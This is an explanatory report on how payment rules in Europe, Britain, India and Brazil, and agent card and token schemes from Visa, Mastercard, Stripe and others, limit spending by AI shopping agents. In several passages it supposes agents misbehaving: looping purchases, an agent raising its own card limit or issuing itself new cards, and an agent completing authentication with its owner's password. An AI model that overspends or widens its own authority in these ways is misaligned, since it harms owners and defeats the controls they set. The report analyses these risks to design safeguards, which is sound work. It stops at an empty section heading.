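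The existing counters will therefore stay in place for some time. The EBA is due to write new technical standards within 12 months of the PSR's publication, and those standards will probably determine whether the counters remain and at what level.

Customers can already limit some of their own spending. PSD2 allows a payer and a provider to agree on a spending limit for a payment instrument, and the Commission's 2023 proposal for the PSR added that the provider could not raise an agreed limit by itself. A separate 2024 regulation requires banks to let customers set a maximum per payment or per day for instant transfers in euros. These limits do little if owners leave them high or never set them, whereas the authentication counters apply to everyone who pays under the exemption.

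The PSR's monitoring duties may matter more for a burst that involves many payers. Monitoring under PSD2 has centred on the payer's account, but the PSR will also require the payee's provider to monitor incoming payments in real time. If 100,000 agents began buying from the same few shops, the shops' providers could see the whole surge, while each agent's bank might see only a handful of odd purchases. Providers will also have to exchange information when they have objective grounds to suspect fraud, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). But both duties are aimed at fraud, so a provider that spots a surge of genuine but mistaken purchases may have no duty to slow it.

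Britain kept its version of the European rules after leaving the EU but has since loosened one of them. *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, previously allowed contactless payments of up to £100 each, with a running limit of £300 or five payments between checks. On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed these limits and let banks set their own, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. The banks made no immediate changes.

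Banks must have strong fraud controls to use this flexibility, and they still have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, for instance after a theft. The FCA expects the flexibility to encourage better fraud prevention, according to Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025). In its revised guidance, the FCA treats a significant rise in fraud as a sign that a bank may be using the exemption improperly, and asks banks to consider letting customers choose their own limits, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026).

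The change applies to payments at shop terminals, so it has little direct effect on agents that buy online. But it shows regulators moving from a fixed limit towards each bank's own judgement. That may work well for preventing fraud, because a bank that has to refund victims has a reason to be careful. It would work less well for stopping runaway agents, because a bank loses little when its customers' agents flood shops with payments that the customers have technically authorised.

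### When the payer is using an agent

The EBA's answers deal with questions from 2018 and 2019 and do not mention AI agents, but their reasoning gives some idea of how the present rules would apply to them.

PSD2 defines a payer as a person or legal entity, which an AI agent is not. The payer is therefore presumably the agent's owner, and the answer about family accounts suggests that the agent would share its owner's allowance on a given card. If the agent clicks "buy" in an online shop, the payer has probably initiated the payment, even if the shop already has the card details, so authentication is required. Authentication is not required when a merchant charges the card under a mandate without any such action. Some cases fall in between. For example, if an agent's use of a service runs down a prepaid balance, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the payer has triggered the refill.

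A human does not strictly have to complete the check. The regulation requires two proofs of the payer's identity. A fingerprint would be hard for software to supply, but a password and a code sent to a phone can also be enough. An agent that controls its owner's computer and has a saved password and access to the owner's messages might pass the check by itself. Providers must take measures against the disclosure of passwords and the unauthorised use of devices, but an owner who deliberately gives an agent the password and control of the device defeats much of that protection.

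Even an owner who keeps control of the phone may not want to use it often. If an agent has a good reason to buy 1,000 ten-cent files one at a time, and the bank counts payments, the owner has to authenticate every sixth purchase, or 166 in all. People who receive that many requests are unlikely to read them all. They may look for a bank that counts the amount spent instead, give the agent a signed permission in advance where a payment system supports one, or add the seller to their list of trusted payees. The bank can let the agent buy from a trusted payee indefinitely without asking again.

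## Central limits on India's UPI and Brazil's Pix

European law sets outer limits, and each bank keeps its own count. India and Brazil each have a single body that writes the rules for the instant-payment system most people use. That body can change the rules for every bank at once and watch the system's total traffic, which no single bank can see. Both bodies used these powers in 2025. The Indian body restricted automated requests that moved no money but had overloaded its system. The Brazilian body lowered the ceiling on payments from a group of institutions after hackers stole hundreds of millions of reais.

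### Who runs the two systems

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people in India pay from their bank accounts through phone apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates it under the supervision of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). In August 2026 UPI carried 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion ($314 billion), an average of about $13 each, according to Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*. In the first half of 2026 it handled 86.7% of India's payments by number but just under 10% of digital payments by value, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account* (2026). A limit on UPI therefore covers most of the small purchases an agent might make in India, but only a small share of the total value of digital payments.

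A typical UPI payment takes ten digital "hops", according to Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025). The payer's app sends the request through a bank to NPCI's central switch, which exchanges messages with the payer's bank and the payee's bank. NPCI and the RBI set the maximum amounts, but the payer's bank can apply a lower limit and refuse the payment.

In April 2025 the RBI let NPCI set the limits on payments to merchants in consultation with banks, but kept its own limit of ₹100,000 on payments between individuals. NPCI consults its members through a steering committee. The NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 24th January 2025* (2025) record support for raising the per-payment limit to ₹500,000, and the committee backed higher limits for certain types of merchant in June. After changes in 2024 and 2025, the main limits were:

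| Type of UPI payment | Largest single payment | Cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | ₹100,000 | ₹100,000 a day |
| Certain verified merchants, such as insurers | Up to ₹500,000 | Up to ₹1,000,000 in 24 hours |
| UPI Lite | ₹1,000 | ₹5,000 held at any time |
| UPI Circle, full delegation | ₹5,000 | ₹15,000 a month |

UPI Lite is a small balance from which people can pay without entering a PIN. An agent that kept buying a ₹10 file could make 500 purchases before a full balance ran out, or more if its owner had turned on automatic top-ups. UPI Circle lets an account holder authorize someone else to pay from the account. The holder can either approve each payment or, under full delegation, let the other person pay without approval within the limits above.

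Brazil's central bank, the Banco Central do Brasil, operates Pix, writes its rules and controls who may take part. Its *Voto 184/2024–BCB* (2024) proposed restricting membership to institutions that the bank had authorised, with deadlines for existing members to apply. The payer's institution checks the customer's limits before sending a payment, and the central bank's system then settles it between institutions within seconds.

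### The outage caused by status checks

Much of UPI's traffic consists of requests that move no money. Apps and banks use them to check an account's balance, list the accounts linked to a phone number, or find out whether an earlier payment went through. Each type of request has its own API (application programming interface), a standard way for one computer system to send requests to another.

UPI suffered four interruptions between 26 March and 12 April 2025, according to Outlook Money. Most had little to do with these requests. Rediff (2025) reports that telecom problems disrupted payments for more than an hour on 26 March and that a network fault caused another outage on 2 April. A person quoted by Business Standard blamed a further disruption on trouble at the State Bank of India, the country's biggest bank.

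The longest outage, on 12 April, came from excessive status checks. NPCI found that some banks had been using the "Check Transaction" API to ask repeatedly about the same payments, including old ones. About half of UPI payments succeeded in the two hours from 11:40 am, and about 80% in the next three, according to India TV (2025). NPCI told the banks to stop, and service recovered at 4:40 pm, Outlook Money reports. NPCI's public record of downtime lists the same five hours, but its April uptime figure of 99.72% is correct only if the two worst hours alone count as downtime.

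When the system slows down, more payments remain unconfirmed, so the banks' software automatically sends more status checks, which can slow the system further. NPCI blamed the volume of checks, but it is less clear whether slow payments had triggered them. In either case, the banks' software resembled the agent that keeps buying a file because it never registers that the purchase has succeeded. But the software was repeating checks rather than purchases, so no budget could have stopped it.

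NPCI already had rules for such requests. In September 2020 it sent banks a guideline on the use of UPI's APIs, including those for status checks and balance enquiries (NPCI 2020). According to Outlook Money, the banks were breaking a rule that allowed three status checks per payment, 90 seconds apart. A participant in the system told Business Standard that existing limits on status checks were not enforced because the ecosystem "works with trusted partners". The same person suggested setting a limit of three, as if that were not already the rule, so it is uncertain what the earlier limit was. But both accounts suggest that NPCI had relied on banks to limit their own requests.

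### Caps on requests that move no money

Within weeks, NPCI issued an order that April, described in IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit 'check transaction' API usage*. Banks had to wait 90 seconds before first checking on a payment and could check at most three times, preferably within two hours. NPCI planned to shorten the wait to between 45 and 60 seconds once it had changed the system's timers. NPCI also barred banks from saving up requests that moved no money and sending them in fast batches.

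A broader circular followed on 21 May, covering ten APIs and taking effect on 1 August. Together the two orders produced these limits:

| Request | Limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a payment | Three checks, the first after 90 seconds | Each payment |
| Account balance | 50 checks in any 24 hours | Each user on each app |
| List of linked accounts | 25 requests a day | Each user on each app |
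| Requests not started by a customer | Restricted from 10 am to 1 pm and from 5 pm to 9:30 pm | The whole system at peak hours |

NPCI also reduced the need for some requests. If the system could not find a payment within the first two hours, the bank was to check the settlement files that NPCI sends out afterwards instead of sending another request. According to Mondaq, banks also had to show customers their updated balance with each payment notification. Without such measures, software would keep requesting the same information despite a cap.

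The limit on status checks grows with the number of payments, so if faulty agents doubled the number of payments, the number of permitted checks would double too. At the August 2026 volume of about 790 million payments a day, three checks per payment would allow almost 2.4 billion checks a day. The May circular therefore also required banks to control the rate at which they sent requests, in transactions per second, as Upstox explains. This applied to requests from customers and from the banks' own systems.

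Banks remained responsible for much of the enforcement, but NPCI required an outside auditor to review their use of the APIs every year. The first reports were due by 31 August 2025, according to Business Standard. The circular also allowed NPCI to penalise banks that broke the rules. NPCI listed 668 banks as live on UPI in April 2025, a manageable number. Google Pay and PhonePe handle around three-quarters of all payments, so changes to those two apps can affect most users. Peter Denton hopes to use this sort of centralisation against runaway agents.

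It is hard to tell how well the caps worked. NPCI recorded no unscheduled downtime from May to August 2025, but the caps only took effect in August, and the order on status checks may have helped. NPCI also recorded none from February 2022 to February 2025, so a few months without downtime were normal. In February 2026 UPI suffered another nationwide disruption, whose cause was unclear in the immediate aftermath, according to The New Indian Express' *UPI goes dark, bringing India’s digital payments to a sudden halt*. To measure the caps' effect, NPCI would need to compare requests per payment before and after them, ideally at banks that had previously sent different amounts of traffic.

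The restrictions also affected useful automated payments. By May 2026 NPCI was enforcing set time windows for recurring debits, according to Republic World's *Morning UPI Failures* (2026). A loan instalment scheduled for 10:30 am could fail because the system gave priority to people paying one another, so banks had to move such payments to quieter hours. This is a simple form of damping, in which the operator delays some automated payments so that others can go through, but customers may see only that their bill has not been paid.

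The bank must also notify the customer at least 24 hours before a recurring debit. If its server fails to send the notification, the payment is blocked. This would prevent a merchant from charging a customer every second under such a mandate, whereas the European arrangement lets a merchant keep refilling a prepaid balance.

NPCI's caps are useful for limiting AI agents because they restrict automated traffic regardless of its value and without identifying the software behind it. But the distinction between customer and system requests will become less clear. Onmanorama's *New UPI rules effective from August 1* (2025) describes the 50 balance checks as user-initiated requests. If an owner tells an agent to check the balance before every purchase, a bank could treat the agent's checks as the user's or as automatic. If it treats them as the user's, they would go through at peak hours, up to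 the cap. The agent could also make another 50 checks through a second app.

### Brazil's limits by hour and device

Brazil's central bank introduced a limit on Pix in 2021, after a rise in "lightning kidnappings" (in which robbers hold victims briefly and force them to hand over money) and robberies involving Pix. It set a limit of R$1,000 on transfers between individuals from 8 pm to 6 am. As Máximo reported for the news agency Agência Brasil, the limit also covered debit cards, transfers within a bank and TED, an older system for transfers between banks, so a robber could not avoid it by making the victim switch from Pix to TED.

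The Banco Central do Brasil resolution applies the R$1,000 limit to the total paid from each account, so splitting a transfer into smaller ones does not get around it, although a victim with two accounts could still lose R$2,000. The central bank also stopped banks from raising customers' limits instantly. This protects someone being robbed at gunpoint, and it would also stop an agent that controls an account from raising its own limit and spending the extra money at once. But the limit covers transfers between individuals, and an agent in a buying loop would probably be paying a company.

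In November 2024 Brazil's central bank limited Pix transfers from any new phone or computer that a customer had not registered with their bank to R$200 per payment and R$1,000 per day. This slows a thief who has stolen a password but not the victim's phone. It would also slow an agent on a new server until the owner registered the server. After that, these limits would no longer apply, even if the agent's software were faulty.

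Brazil's central bank continues to adjust the limits. Its list of planned work (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026) included limits for contactless Pix and for payments made without sending customers to their bank's app. Payments without that redirect could suit AI assistants, because a customer can complete a purchase without leaving the service that started it. In June, *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026) amended the general instruction on Pix limits.

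### The attacks of 2025 and the R$15,000 ceiling

Many smaller Brazilian institutions connect to the central bank's network through technology providers. In mid-2025, attackers used credentials sold by an employee of one provider, C&M Software, to get into its systems and take hundreds of millions of reais from its clients. On 29 August, attackers used another provider, Sinqia, to send about R$710 million in unauthorised Pix payments, some of which the institutions later recovered. Both attacks took the institutions' own money, so limits on individual customers offered little protection.

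On 5 September the central bank set a limit of R$15,000 on each Pix or TED payment from payment institutions it had not authorised and from institutions that connected through technology providers (Correio Braziliense, 2025). The bank's president, Gabriel Galípolo, said at a press conference that the attacks had not caused losses to customers but had followed repeated patterns, according to a summary by the consultancy BrownPipe.

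The R$15,000 ceiling applies to each payment, not to an institution's total, so moving R$710 million takes more than 47,000 payments. This gives the institution and the central bank more chances to notice an attack. But software can send that many payments quickly, so the ceiling would offer much less protection without a velocity check or rapid monitoring.

Banco Central do Brasil also closed a way around the rule. Its *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) states that an institution connecting through a provider cannot send a TED payment of R$15,000 or more even by using the central bank's emergency web interface. The law firm Demarest explains that an institution can qualify for an exemption from the Pix ceiling if its provider has completed the central bank's accreditation process and an assurance report supports the institution's case. Institutions therefore have a commercial reason to improve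 their security, since those that do can send larger payments again.

Later changes gave providers eight months instead of four to adapt to the new requirements and kept the ceiling in place until their accreditation was complete, according to SB24Horas. The central bank also brought forward the deadline for some unauthorised institutions to apply for authorisation, to between January and May 2026 (Banco Central do Brasil, 2025).

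This restriction is closer to damping than a customer's spending cap is. The central bank saw a danger in one type of connection and restricted every institution that used it, including those that attackers had not touched. It acted a week after the Sinqia attack, but more than two months after attackers had first used the method on C&M's clients. A central operator could lower the ceiling for all agents that depend on a faulty piece of software, if it could identify those agents.

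### Recovering money after a fraud

Pix payments settle within seconds, so Brazil also has a procedure for recovering money afterwards, the Special Return Mechanism (MED). A victim reports the fraud to their bank, and the bank that received the money blocks whatever remains in the account while the two banks investigate. The original version had difficulty recovering money that thieves had already moved to other accounts. A new version, MED 2.0, traces the money through those accounts.

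Banco Central do Brasil says MED 2.0 is meant to recover more money, identify the accounts involved and make fraud more expensive to commit. Work began in June 2024, and the central bank published the rules in August 2025 but still listed MED 2.0 as work in progress in March 2026. The mechanism can undo some of the damage from a fraud, but no one can report the fraud until the first payment has gone through. It covers fraud and banks' operational failures, not ordinary disputes between buyers and sellers, so the owner of an agent that bought the same file a thousand times would probably have to ask the seller for a refund.

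The effect of any one of these measures on fraud is difficult to isolate. The night-time limit reached all banks at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and criminals could respond by acting during the day. The R$15,000 ceiling would be easier to study because it affected only some institutions. Researchers could compare fraud losses at those institutions with losses at similar ones outside the rule, but they would have to account for the security improvements that the same reforms required, which could also reduce large thefts.

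### AI assistants on UPI

India has begun to test payments by AI agents. In October 2025 NPCI and Razorpay, an Indian payment company, announced a pilot with OpenAI that let people shop through ChatGPT. Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* reports that Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part and that the online grocer Bigbasket was among the first sellers. Razorpay said the service used UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, another UPI feature.

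Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside in their bank account for several later purchases from one merchant. Banks currently cap each reserved sum at ₹10,000 (about $105) and hold it for up to 90 days, Republic World reports. In a later pilot on Anthropic's assistant Claude, a limited group of users could buy food and groceries within a conversation. They authorised one spending limit per merchant, and Claude could then make several purchases without asking again, according to The Paypers. Pilots shown at the 2026 AI Impact Summit also involved the Indian company Gnani.ai, according to Mondaq's *FinTales March 2026*.

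Reserve Pay has the bank set the money aside at the outset, which prevents the overspending that can occur when a card budget's running total lags behind purchases. An agent stuck in a loop can spend only what its owner has reserved, though a full block would still cover 1,000 purchases at ₹10 a file.

For UPI as a whole, the number of purchases could be a bigger problem than their value. In August 2026 UPI handled an average of about 9,150 payments a second. If 100,000 faulty agents each tried to buy a file every second, they would generate about 11 times that traffic without any owner exceeding the ₹10,000 limit. NPCI would need to limit the rate of these payments as well as their total value, much as it already requires banks to control the rate of their requests.

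NPCI has been developing a national standard for agent payments, the Unified Agent Protocol, which would register and verify agents and record the limits of their authority. It planned to launch the protocol at a fintech conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry the night before that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the protocol still needed the RBI's clearance. The unresolved questions included how to protect users and who would be liable when an agent "goes rogue". NPCI expected to work on them for several months before seeking approval again.

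The delay shows that a central authority can hold back an entire national system for agent payments before agents cause trouble. It did not remove agents from UPI, because Pine Labs, another Indian payment company, had already launched P3P, a protocol that lets an agent make UPI payments after one authorisation from the user. A registry would let NPCI restrict agents more precisely in future, since it could tell registered agents from people. NPCI would still need to detect owners who gave an unregistered agent their phone and PIN.

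Officials might also revisit the ₹10,000 cap and the 90-day period for agents, according to the people who described the planned protocol to Reuters. A higher cap would make household grocery orders more convenient. Sakhuja argues in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* that users should be able to limit both individual payments and cumulative spending. She gives the example of an agent that exceeds a weekly budget because it treats two instructions separately. A limit on each Reserve Pay block would not prevent this if the two instructions led to blocks with different merchants.

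She also wants people to be able to withdraw an agent's authority immediately from one place. A draft RBI rule published in November 2026 would partly allow this by requiring banks to offer customers a "stop switch" that blocks new payments from an account, new mandates, and registrations on new UPI apps. But *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) explains that existing recurring mandates would continue. If an agent's spending permission counted as an existing mandate, the agent could keep buying after the owner pressed the switch. The RBI asked for comments by 14 December, so it could still address this in the final rule.

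### Accounts and payments outside the limits

The same draft would let customers set an overall daily limit across all of a bank's digital payment channels. This would prevent an agent from using up a UPI limit and then continuing with a card from the same bank. It would not combine accounts at different banks, and neither does Brazil's night-time limit. An operator that can see payments from every bank is better placed to add them up, but it needs rules for linking accounts to one person and telling the banks when that person has reached a shared limit.

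UPI's limits also don't cover card payments unless they run over UPI. The RBI and the Banco Central do Brasil have an advantage over NPCI because each regulates several kinds of payment. Brazil's central bank used that authority when it applied the night-time limit to debit cards and TED. NPCI can change UPI's rules and is developing a separate agent protocol for RuPay, India's domestic card network, but Visa and Mastercard operate their own networks.

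Even on UPI, the operator cannot judge an agent's plans from its payments. Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, reports that under the proposed agent protocol, NPCI would verify the agent and record its transactions but would not be told what the agent bought. A small payment to a large online marketplace could be for groceries or for something harmful, and the same spending cap would apply to both.

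Central limits are even harder to apply to foreign services. An Indian agent that rents a server abroad with a foreign card need not use UPI, and if it pays with stablecoins from a wallet it already controls, it may not need an Indian bank either. The server would keep running even if NPCI cut its request caps to zero.

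## Agent cards and payment tokens from Visa, Mastercard and payment processors

When an agent rents a server abroad with a Visa or Mastercard card, the card network's limits apply instead of UPI's. How closely the network can control the agent depends on how the agent got the card. If its owner gave it the card number, the payment looks much like any other online purchase. Banks find such agents hard to spot, though JPMorgan Chase has been trying to block them.

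Visa and Mastercard want agents to pay instead with tokens, which stand in for the card number and work only within set limits. Shops that store customers' cards also use tokens, and Visa (2026) announced that it would enable a service on 30 October to help companies that store cards obtain them more reliably. An agent's token differs because the network can identify its holder as an agent. Visa requires intermediaries that sign up an agent company for tokens to record the company's type as "AI_AGENT".

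### From registration to payment

Visa calls its scheme Visa Intelligent Commerce. *Intelligent Commerce*, a developer guide from Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, gives the example of a customer who wants an agent to find black running shoes in size 10.5 for no more than $150.

The company behind the agent must first join Visa's agent registry, which lets Visa verify the agent's digital signature whenever the agent asks for payment details. It must also join the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which agents sign their requests to online shops so that the shops can recognise them. Visa must approve the company's software before it can handle real payments. A company can register in its own name or through an "agent enabler", which holds one Visa identifier for several agent companies and must include a code for the relevant company in every request.

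The customer then adds a card. Visa creates a token for it, and the agent's company keeps the token instead of the card number. The card's issuer can accept the customer's device, refuse it, or ask for further proof, such as a code sent by text message. An issuer that distrusts agents can therefore stop one before it buys anything. The customer also sets up a passkey, a credential stored on a phone or computer that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Without a passkey, the agent can't submit a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exception.

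The customer uses the passkey to approve the instruction to buy shoes. The agent's request must include an amount above which the payment should fail, an expiry time and a description, according to Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, which covers Visa's platform for accepting payments. The merchant's name and the quantity are optional. The sample request sets the threshold at $10,000 and leaves the merchant's name blank, even though the accompanying prompt mentions Best Buy. A developer who copied this sample would have an agent with hardly any restrictions.

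Next, the agent shows the customer some shoes. Once the customer has chosen a pair, the agent asks Visa for payment credentials for that price and that shop, and enters them at the shop's checkout. The shop's acquirer sends an authorization request as usual. Visa says it compares the agent's request with the customer's instruction, and then compares the shop's authorization request with the agent's request. If the shop tried to charge $180 for $120 shoes, the amounts in the two requests would not match.

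Some of these checks establish who is paying, and others restrict what they can spend:

| Check | What it confirms | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's registration and signature | Which company's agent is asking | Identity |
| Issuer's check when the card is added | The card belongs to the customer | Identity |
| Passkey | The customer approved the instruction | Identity |
| Threshold and expiry time | The payment is within the approved amount and period | Spending |
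| Comparison of the three requests | The shop is charging what the customer approved | Spending |

A faulty agent can pass every identity check, because it is registered, the card is real and the customer did approve the instruction. Only the spending checks can stop it, and they can't detect whether it is buying the right thing. The sample authorization request in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* contains the amount and the shop's name, category and location, but no list of goods. An issuer could see from such a request that the agent was spending $120 at a shoe shop, but not that it had ordered the wrong size.

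In the shoe example, the customer has to choose a pair before the agent can get credentials, which should prevent a buying loop. With a broader instruction, the threshold would limit a loop's total spending only if Visa applies it to the sum of the payments rather than to each one. An agent can also update an instruction after the customer has approved it. Visa says it authenticates all of the user's instructions, and this would need to include any update that raised the amount.

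Registration gives Visa an option that individual banks lack. If the 100,000 faulty shopping agents all came from one registered company, Visa could refuse that company's requests for credentials without blocking anyone else's payments. This would be close to what Peter Denton means when he calls payment systems choke points. But the checks Visa describes compare each payment with its own instruction. A million valid requests from the same company could pass them all, so Visa would have to notice the surge and decide to intervene.

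### What works already

Visa announced that users would be able to preset dollar limits, types of merchant or requests for their approval, and that these settings would load directly into its processing network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa's own overview is more cautious, saying that the product is still in development and deployment and that its illustrations show potential features. The documentation for purchase instructions is labeled "pilot", and Cybersource warns that its passkey service may contain bugs or unfinished work.

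Part of Visa's system for restricting where an agent can shop is still unfinished. The agent tells Visa which shop it has chosen, and the shop's acquirer identifies the shop separately in the authorization request. These identifiers may differ, so Visa needs a way to link them. Visa's overview lists this link as a requirement and refers merchants to an initial proposal. Until the link works reliably, Visa will find it easier to enforce a limit on the amount than a restriction on the merchant.

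Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay. Stripe can obtain agent tokens from either network, with limits that reflect what the customer wants, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. An agent can use the same token with any seller that accepts such payments, and the network verifies and authorizes each payment. Sellers can't see how much the agent has spent elsewhere, so only the network or the issuer can keep that total.

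Few purchases depend on these systems so far. The Paypers reports that Visa was still piloting a version of its service that also accepts other networks' cards. Developers' documents can show how a limit should work, but not how it performs when thousands of agents fail at once.

### Permission for a single checkout

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common procedure for buying from online shops through an AI assistant. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains how ChatGPT uses it. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. At checkout, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment provider with an "allowance" that restricts their use. The provider returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop. The shop charges the token through its provider, much as it would for any other order.

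Each allowance must contain six fields, which the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page defines:

| Field | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Reason | One-time use, the only option so far |
| Maximum amount | The most the shop may charge, so 5,000 means $50.00 |
| Currency | The currency of that amount |
| Merchant | The only shop that may use the token |
| Checkout session | The particular purchase it is for |
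| Expiry | The date and time when it stops working |

Adyen, another payment company, uses the same fields. Worldpay also supports the protocol, but only for guest purchases. It doesn't support 3DS (the usual way card issuers authenticate online buyers) or the exemptions from Europe's strong customer authentication, so its version will be hard to use for many European purchases.

Under these restrictions, a thief who stole a token for a $49 purchase could not spend $60 with it or use it in another shop. The shop's provider enforces them, not the buyer's bank. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent, rather than the buyer, sets the maximum amount to match the transaction total. The maximum therefore prevents the shop from overcharging but doesn't stop the agent from buying too much.

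A maximum on each token would not stop the looping agent described earlier, which buys a $49 file every second. Each attempt opens a new checkout session, for which the agent can request a new token with a maximum of $49. After a minute it has made 60 purchases and spent $2,940, even though every token has worked as intended. ChatGPT's requirement that the user approve the purchase should prevent this. Without such a requirement, the loop will run until the provider restricts the number of requests or the buyer's card reaches a limit.

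The protocol lets a developer attach a key to a request so that accidentally sending it twice won't create two tokens. This helps when a reply gets lost and the software resends the request as a retry. The looping agent doesn't treat its repeat as a retry, so it would start a new checkout with a new key.

Stripe's version of these tokens, the shared payment token, has more uses. Stripe built it in late 2025 to let agents start payments without revealing card details, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The agent sets the maximum amount and expiry, chooses which seller may use the token, and can revoke it at any time. Some sellers can charge the token more than once. The billing company Lago lets a business attach one to a customer's account and charge later invoices to it automatically. Once the token expires or reaches its limit, Stripe rejects the payment. Stripe's *The Shared Payment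 Granted Token object* lists both the maximum amount and the amount captured in the token's record.

Used this way, the maximum amount becomes a cumulative budget, but it may take effect too late. Suppose an agent has a $200 token for a data service that bills at the end of each month, and a bug makes it use $5,000 worth of data in one night. Stripe will refuse to collect $5,000 from the token, which protects the owner's card. But the agent has already used the data, leaving the service and the owner to argue over the bill. A token can slow the agent only if the service charges often or stops serving customers whose tokens can't cover what they have used.

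### Cards for business agents

Companies can also give each agent a virtual card, which is a card number without a plastic card. Ramp sells such cards. Stripe lets its customers issue cards to agents, with limits on how much they can spend and where. An agent that books travel might have a card that works only with airlines and hotels. For a one-off purchase, a company can create a card that stops working after one use.

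Some card companies set default spending limits or require customers to set their own. Stripe gives a new card a $500 daily limit if the customer sets none, and caps each payment at $10,000. Lithic's *Spend Limits* describes default limits of $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month for some accounts. According to *Card Controls*, Mastercard requires companies using one of its commercial card services to put at least one limit on every virtual card, such as a maximum of one payment per quarter.

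Stripe's spending limits cap only the amount spent, and it suggests that businesses check the number of payments, among other things, themselves. Other card companies have built-in limits on the number. Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* lets a company cap the number or value of payments in any window from ten seconds to about a month. The cap can apply to each card separately or to all the cards on an account combined, so an agent with five cards on the same account need not have five budgets. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* includes "cooldown" periods, which can require a wait of, for example, a minute or an hour between purchases on a card.

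Refunds can undermine a spending limit. Suppose an agent buys a $900 laptop, returns it for a refund, and then buys it again because of a bug. If the agent's Lithic card has a monthly limit of $1,000, the refund doesn't restore the allowance, so the card declines the second purchase. If the card has a lifetime limit of $1,000, the allowance is restored once the refund clears, and the agent can keep buying and returning the laptop. The owner loses little money, but the shop has to process every order and return.

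An agent may also be able to change its own limits. Through Stripe's connector for AI assistants, a business can let agents create cards and cardholders. Stripe also suggests that agents could monitor their budgets, ask for more money and freeze cards after suspicious payments. But an agent that can edit a card's settings could raise its own limit, and one that can create cards might give itself a new card with a new $500 allowance. Highnote says that detaching a limit from a card and reattaching it resets its count. A company that wants a firm limit should give those permissions to a person or a separate system.

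### Payments that outrun the count

A cumulative budget works only if the running total is up to date. Stripe's totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, and Highnote says the results of its spending rules may take up to 15 seconds to appear. Lithic calls its totals "eventually consistent", meaning that they catch up but may be out of date when the next payment arrives. It acknowledges that spending can therefore exceed the limit in some cases.

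The number of purchases that get through can be worked out as follows. Let *N* be the number that fits within the budget, *r* the number of purchases per second and *L* the delay in seconds. The issuer does not see purchase *N* until *L* seconds after the agent makes it. In the meantime the agent makes another *rL* − 1 purchases, so the total is:

*N* + *rL* − 1

For an agent making $5 purchases with a $500 daily budget, *N* is 100. If the total always lags by the full delay, and no other limit or check intervenes, the agent can spend:

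| Purchases per second | 15-second delay | 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $570 (114 purchases) | $645 (129 purchases) |
| 10 | $1,245 (249 purchases) | $1,995 (399 purchases) |
| 100 | $7,995 (1,599 purchases) | $15,495 (3,099 purchases) |

The excess depends on the agent's speed and the price, not on the budget. At 100 purchases a second with a 30-second delay, cutting the budget from $500 to $50 would only reduce the loss from $15,495 to $15,045.

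An agent that fills in checkout forms in a browser is unlikely to make even one purchase a second. Ten purchases a second is more plausible if a program buys directly from a seller's API, or if many copies of an agent share a card. Card companies designed these totals mainly to control spending by people, who buy far more slowly.

Limits on the number of payments can also take effect late. If Highnote's one-minute cooldown relied on a count that was 15 seconds old, an agent making ten $5 purchases a second could complete 150 of them, worth $750, before the cooldown began.

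Delays in spending totals don't affect a per-transaction ceiling, because the issuer can judge each payment without knowing about the others. But a ceiling would not stop a stream of $5 purchases. A prepaid balance may be better protection. When a payment is approved, Stripe deducts the amount from the business's balance and holds it in reserve, and it declines any payment the balance can't cover. If those holds take effect immediately, a business that has loaded only $500 can't have much more than $500 of purchases approved, even if its spending totals are out of date. Lithic similarly recommends its separate balance service to customers who need exact figures. However, several agents may draw on the same balance, so one agent stuck in a loop could leave the others unable to pay.

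### Two seconds to decide

A business can also approve each purchase itself. Stripe forwards every request that passes the card's limits to the business's server and waits two seconds for an answer. The server can check whether the shop matches the agent's task and whether the agent has made too many recent attempts. It can also keep its own count as requests arrive, without waiting for Stripe's totals. Without such a server, Stripe approves any payment it has no reason to decline.

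Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* says that if a business's server doesn't answer in time, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to the business's settings. Some businesses can also use a service called Autopilot, which applies more detailed rules.

This choice matters most during a burst. Suppose the server can handle 50 requests a second and faulty agents send 500. Many requests will time out. If the business has chosen to approve payments after a timeout, its own count can't block them, and only the card's other limits can. If it has chosen to decline them, the burst stops, but so do legitimate purchases by its other agents. A person stranded at a hotel might prefer a card that still works when the computers fail, but a company running hundreds of agents would usually be wiser to let their payments fail, since an agent can try again later.

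When the card network can't reach Stripe, it can decide whether to approve a payment under rules set in advance, if the business has its own range of card numbers and has signed up for this service. The business's own server can't refuse the payment, but according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the business can see afterwards that it went through this way.

### Charges after approval

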